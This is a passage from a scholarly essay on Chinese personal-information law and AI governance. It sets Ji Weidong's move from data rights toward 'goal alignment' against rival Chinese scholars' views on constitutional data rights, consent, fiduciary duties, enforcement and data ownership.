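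By 2026 Ji's subject was AI governance across borders. The UNU blog's account of his speech in Shanghai mixes his arguments with its own commentary. It describes China's data laws as baseline safety guarantees, combined with controlled data markets, but does not attribute that description to Ji. It does attribute to him the view that governance cannot rely solely on abstract AI ethics or on aligning AI with universal values, because values differ between civilisations. It presents "goal alignment" as the alternative, which means making systems predictable, auditable and controllable.

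That is in some tension with the 2025 paper, where Ji says procedures need a basic social consensus to supply their values. There he looks to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which the paper describes as based on universal human rights. The two positions are compatible if he means that states should negotiate common standards without programming one morality into every machine. Still, an auditor needs a standard to check a system against, and a surveillance system can be predictable and auditable while tracking people who have done nothing wrong.

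Ji divides the work among three groups. Governments set enforceable rules, including lists of critical data much like those in the DSL. Companies build the rules into their products and audit them, and international organisations coordinate standards and certification. Ji gives the people affected by AI decisions no comparable role, and he does not mention privacy here. This is a marked change from his earlier view that the losing party should have a proper hearing.

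Ji's *加速主義* (2026) examines American accelerationism, the belief that society should speed up technological change even if existing institutions collapse. It doesn't discuss data rights, but it shows that he still fears a merger of corporate and state power. He explains that the philosopher Nick Land prefers "exit", the freedom to leave, to "voice", the chance to protest and be heard. The distinction is useful for judging the PIPL, although Ji doesn't apply it there. Refusing consent, withdrawing it and deleting data are mostly forms of exit, and the law provides much less for voice, which Ji's fair procedures depend on.

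The emphasis of Ji's published work has moved from rights towards governance, though the evidence is a few essays and one second-hand report of a speech. The change is smaller than it looks, because even his earlier papers on AI dealt more with institutions and procedure than with any specific right over data.

### An AI law still in preparation

The summary introducing Ji's Caixin essay *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* (2026) calls for a dedicated law on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as a form of institutional innovation. China's legislative plans are broader. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports that in May the State Council promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan was more cautious. It told the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, but made its consideration depend on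 circumstances.

In November, Ministry of Justice official Yang Xiangbin was still urging progress on AI legislation, according to the Beijing News report *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). Local governments are writing their own rules, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes this as scouting the way for national regulation. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also notes new AI clauses in the revised Cybersecurity Law, but mentions no amendment to the PIPL or the DSL.

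Zhi wants the future law to emphasize innovation and remove obstacles to the flow of data, while protecting privacy and preventing algorithmic discrimination. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University wants it to establish who has the power to decide each question and what procedure they must follow. Dai's proposal is closer to Ji's approach, and it could fill the gap in Article 24 if legislators gave people affected by a decision a hearing before someone other than the company that made it.

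## Where other Chinese scholars disagree

The scholars who hold the main rival positions disagree about whether people need a constitutional right over personal information, and about what such a right would let people do. They do not argue with Ji directly. Five of them set out their views in articles published between 2020 and 2022, and none cites him, so his place among them is an inference from what each side wrote.

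### Reading the right out of the existing text

Zhang Xiang, of Peking University, starts from the words "pursuant to the Constitution" in the PIPL. Such phrases used to be a formality, but in Zhang's view they have mattered more since 2018, when the NPC's Law Committee became the Constitution and Law Committee and began explaining which constitutional provisions supported a bill. In 2021, for example, it argued at length that a change in population policy was compatible with Article 25. In its short paragraph on the PIPL, the committee cited three provisions but did not say which of them protects personal information, or how strongly.

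Zhang fills the gap by dividing personal information between two articles of the Constitution. Records of calls and messages fall under Article 40, on correspondence, and most other personal information falls under Article 38, on dignity. The "bundle" of rights is then a scholar's name for several protections that the Constitution already contains. Zhang keeps these protections separate because Article 40 sets strict conditions for inspecting correspondence, which officials could escape if all data came under one looser right. The bundle can also include other rights, such as the right to equality when an algorithm treats people differently.

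The 2018 decision that treated motorists' phone records as correspondence supports the first half of this scheme. The shopper, however, depends on Article 38, and Zhang admits that scholars have not settled how to judge interferences under it that are milder than insult or libel. The existing text may well be enough for phone records, but it offers only a starting point for inferences drawn from shopping.

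Zheng Xianjun (2024), in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, makes the bolder claim that people have a fundamental right to own and dispose of their data, and that this right is primarily a defence against the state. Zheng argues that only a statute may limit the right, that any limit must be proportionate, and that even the legislature may not infringe its core, which is defined by dignity. Zheng objects to scholars who base data rights on the Constitution's instructions to the legislature, because this reduces the right to a state duty to protect people and no longer restrains the state itself.

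That is a serious objection in a country where the state holds so much data. The idea of ownership is harder to defend. A purchase record describes something the shopper and the shop did together, and it is not obvious why only one of them should own it. Zhang makes a similar point against ownership in general. In the classic theory, people own what they make by their own labour, but personal data come from dealings with others and have a public side from the start.

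Ji would probably like Zhang's method, since in 2003 he wanted the Constitution's meaning to develop through interpretation. But he wanted judges to interpret it in real cases. Zhang offers a justification within constitutional scholarship, which no official has to accept.

### A right that a statute creates

In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), written before the PIPL, Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences opposed the plan to regulate personal information through the Civil Code. Zhou thinks control over personal information is a new public-law right, which exists only once a statute has listed its contents.

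The argument depends on how this right differs from privacy. Chinese law first protected *yinsi*, or shameful secrets. A 1956 decision let courts hear cases about them in private, and in 1981 the Supreme People's Court explained that such cases generally involved sexual behaviour or crimes of insulting women. Later, when courts treated privacy as a separate right, they often asked whether a disclosure had lowered the person's standing in society. The shopper's claim would fail that test, because a shop that infers an illness without telling anyone has not damaged the shopper's reputation.

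Everybody also has a duty to respect privacy, and Zhou shows why a duty that broad cannot work for personal information. People form impressions of those they meet and share them with friends. If the duty to obtain consent applied to "any organisation or individual", ordinary gossip would become unlawful processing. The duty should therefore fall on organisations that process data systematically. The PIPL partly did this by exempting processing by individuals for personal or household purposes.

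A public-law right has two practical advantages: it binds state bodies as well as companies, and a regulator can act on a breach without proof that anyone suffered damage. But a later statute can take away a right that an earlier one created. Zhou compares the right with consumer and environmental rights, which also took shape in their own statutes, but the comparison does not resolve this problem. Zhang reports that, after the PIPL passed, Zhou read its phrase "pursuant to the Constitution" as a sign that the PIPL is the basic law of its field and not a branch of civil law. This is a better answer to the objection, because the Constitution could then set a minimum and the statute could supply the details.

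Ji's own requests before 2021 were statutory too, and close in spirit to Zhou's list of duties for those who process data.

### The case for leaving the Constitution alone

Liu Zhiqiang, of Guangzhou University, argues against scholars who since 2019 have presented "digital human rights" as a fourth generation of human rights. The first generation consists of civil and political rights, the second of economic, social and cultural rights, and the third of collective rights such as the right to development. Liu argues that a new generation must change who holds the rights, who owes the duties and how the two relate, and that digital rights change none of these. Individuals hold digital rights against states and companies, which must sometimes act and sometimes refrain from acting, and second-generation rights already had that structure.

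Liu gives persuasive examples of technology endangering rights that people already have. A blacklist compiled from data may treat people as guilty without proof, which violates the presumption of innocence. A biased hiring program threatens the right to work.

This argument works better against the "fourth generation" label than against a constitutional right. Liu says an unlisted right is fundamental only if it expresses human dignity, understood as personal autonomy, and is indispensable to a person's existence and development. Liu concedes that control over one's own data meets the first test and could count as a fundamental right. A few pages later, however, Liu lists "information autonomy", along with deletion and portability, among the claims that fail the second test. The article therefore leaves unresolved whether control over one's own data, the most important candidate, is a fundamental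 right.

The second test is also less clear than it looks. Education, medical care and work pass it, but access to them increasingly depends on data. In Ji's example, someone with a red health code during the epidemic could not move about freely. Liu could correctly reply that this was a matter of personal liberty, which the Constitution already protects. But the person also needed to know why the code was red and how to correct it, and the existing right to liberty does not obviously include either.

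Liu also worries, more practically, that each new constitutional right gives the state new duties and so expands what officials may do in that right's name. The Civil Code already lets people see, correct and delete their information, and they can sue. Ji shares Liu's distrust of official power, but he thinks existing statutes leave a gap when a court relies on a company's software.

### Whether consent can still protect anyone

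Few of these scholars have much faith in notice and consent. Zhang describes users who must give up either the service or their privacy, and who cannot judge what a company may learn by combining many harmless records. The PIPL's ban on refusing service to people who withhold consent eases the first problem but not the second. Even Zhou, who wants people to have control, admits that they will mostly click "agree", and that constant requests raise costs and slow the flow of data. Zhou would make some powers compulsory and only encourage others, such as portability. Zhou would also give companies their own incentives to protect data.

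Yu Chengfeng (2021), in *信息隐私权的宪法时刻*, gives the fullest explanation of why individual control over personal information stopped working. Control suited the databases of the 1970s, which processed structured records by fixed rules, because people could find out what a record said about them and have it corrected. Big data analysis looks for patterns across whole populations and sorts people into groups that they do not know exist. It can affect people without identifying them. For example, a shop's program can learn from thousands of customers which purchases go with which illness. A shopper who refuses to let the shop analyse their records is protected, but the program still learns from the other customers.

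Yu, who teaches at Beihang University, wants to base data protection on trust, following the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of the "information fiduciary". Trust law exists because one party knows more and the other is vulnerable, so it forbids those who invite trust to betray it. Under this model, a company that holds people's data would owe them care whatever terms they had clicked to accept. Yu also compares privacy to clean air, which no one can secure alone.

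Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, reaches a similar result in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* (2022) by asking why people began to protect personal information. Before computers, most of it circulated freely, and the law protected only secrets. Computers did not change people's personalities, but they did change the dangers, which now include fraud, stalking, voter manipulation and monopoly. Mei therefore treats consent as accepting a risk after a warning, not as authorisation. Most of the danger comes later, when the company uses the data.

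Recent Chinese history gives this view some support. Zhou recounts that legislators added personal information to the draft general part of the Civil Code only after the case of Xu Yuyu, a student who died in 2016 after a telephone fraud. The harm in her case was the loss of her money and her life, not embarrassment over a secret.

Mei would match each restriction to the size of the risk, with tighter limits on facial recognition than the PIPL sets and looser ones for small new companies, scientific research and the data of the dead. This approach is sensible, but it leaves out part of what people want from the law. Mei concedes that the right to see one's data has little to do with preventing risk, and that the right to move data to another company is not directly connected to it. Ji's idea of fair procedure depends on the right to see one's data, because nobody can contest a decision without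 seeing the information behind it.

The trust theory has a different weakness, which is that a company that earns its money from advertising has a constant incentive to betray its users, so a duty of loyalty protects them only as far as it is enforced. A defender of self-determination such as Zheng could also object that, under both theories, someone else decides which uses of a person's data are acceptable.

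It is probably best to keep consent for choices that people can understand. Guo Bing knew what the safari park wanted when it asked for a face scan, so the right to refuse was useful to him. That right is much less useful against an inference that nobody has described in advance.

Zhang tries to preserve an individual right without basing it on control. The right would protect the free development of personality, and the test would be whether someone's use of data interferes with that. For data that companies already hold, encryption and anonymisation might then matter more than the right to demand a copy. The state might also have to act against recommendation systems that narrow what people see, even when they run on anonymised data, which the PIPL does not cover. But it is hard to say when a recommendation interferes with a personality. Zhang cites the German Lebach case, in which the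 Constitutional Court weighed a television film about a crime against the future of one man who had taken part in it. A court could hardly do the same for millions of recommendations a day.

On this question Ji is closest to Yu. Both attribute something like sovereign power to the platforms, draw on German systems theory, and want open argument to test the rules. But Yu wants the public to take part when privacy standards are being set, which could help the shopper, while Ji wants people to get a hearing after a particular decision has gone against them, which would help the traveller with a low credit score.

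### The state or the platform

Zheng thinks the main purpose of a data right is to defend people against the state. History supports this view. As Zhang points out, Germany's data protection law of 1977 owed much to public fear of government databases, and in 1983 the country's Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" in a case about the national census. Zhang adds a rule that officials may not process personal information without legal authority, even if the person agrees. This rule makes sense because few people feel free to refuse the police.

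Zhang also accepts that the state must protect people from platforms. But platforms have constitutional rights to property and to run their businesses, so the state may intervene only under a statute and in proportion to the harm. This partly answers Zheng's fear that a duty to protect will displace the defence against the state, but the answer is weaker because Chinese courts cannot strike down a disproportionate statute.

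Yu is wary of both public and private power. Yu argues that Chinese legislation has put security and administrative control first, so public bodies often escape the rules and data protection becomes a way of managing the internet. Yu also warns that public and private power may collude. Ji's example of the Supreme People's Court and Sesame Credit is such a combination, which puts him firmly on Yu's side on this point.

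### Who would enforce it

Zhang thinks that a right against the state means little unless people can take the state to court, and criticises the PIPL for relying on internal correction when public bodies break the rules. Mei doubts the value of private suits in general. Misuse of data usually increases the chance of harm without causing a loss that a court can measure, so damages are small or zero. Guo Bing's award of about 1,000 yuan would not deter a large company. Mei and Zhou both prefer regulators, who need not prove damage, and Mei wants them to impose heavy fines. This approach works better against companies, such as the supplier of AI training data that the police penalised in 2025, than against state bodies, which face no fines under the PIPL.

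Yu argues that privacy can be given constitutional status by organising civil, criminal and administrative law around the aim of limiting power over information. This requires neither an amendment nor judges who apply the Constitution. The tools include disclosure of algorithms, risk assessments, expert committees, press exposure and public-interest suits. The phone records decision is good evidence that something like this can happen.

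But Yu also calls the drafting of the PIPL a "constitutional moment", the American scholar Bruce Ackerman's term for rare periods when a mobilised public remakes the constitutional order. Experts and members of the public did influence the PIPL with their suggestions, but that is far less than the mass mobilisation Ackerman describes. Press exposure, too, works only if journalists can publish what they find about officials.

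Constitutional review by courts, which Ji demanded in earlier work, would address Zhang's complaint more completely than anything Yu suggests. It is also the least likely of these proposals to succeed, and Ji does not press for it in his later papers on AI.

### From privacy to ownership

The debate has since moved towards who may profit from data. Cheng Mai (2025), in *数据确权的宪法之维*, argues that the branches of law conflict because they start from different values, and that each side can find support in the Constitution. A company can appeal to property and an individual to dignity. Cheng calls this level of agreement "first-order" consensus and thinks only "second-order" consensus can settle the dispute. Presumably, this means that people who disagree about values may still agree on how to balance them.

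Cheng also observes that government bodies at every level have their own interests in data. This complicates every theory in which the state protects the individual from the platform, because the state also has a claim to the data. Cheng proposes a system of shared holding designed to encourage the collection and use of data. It might give the shopper some of the value of the receipts, but that share would not let the shopper object to what others do with them.

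Ji would recognise the shift from values to ways of settling disputes, since he has approached constitutional questions that way since 2003. His rule that nobody may judge their own case would then also apply to the government whenever it decides who may hold data that it wants for itself.
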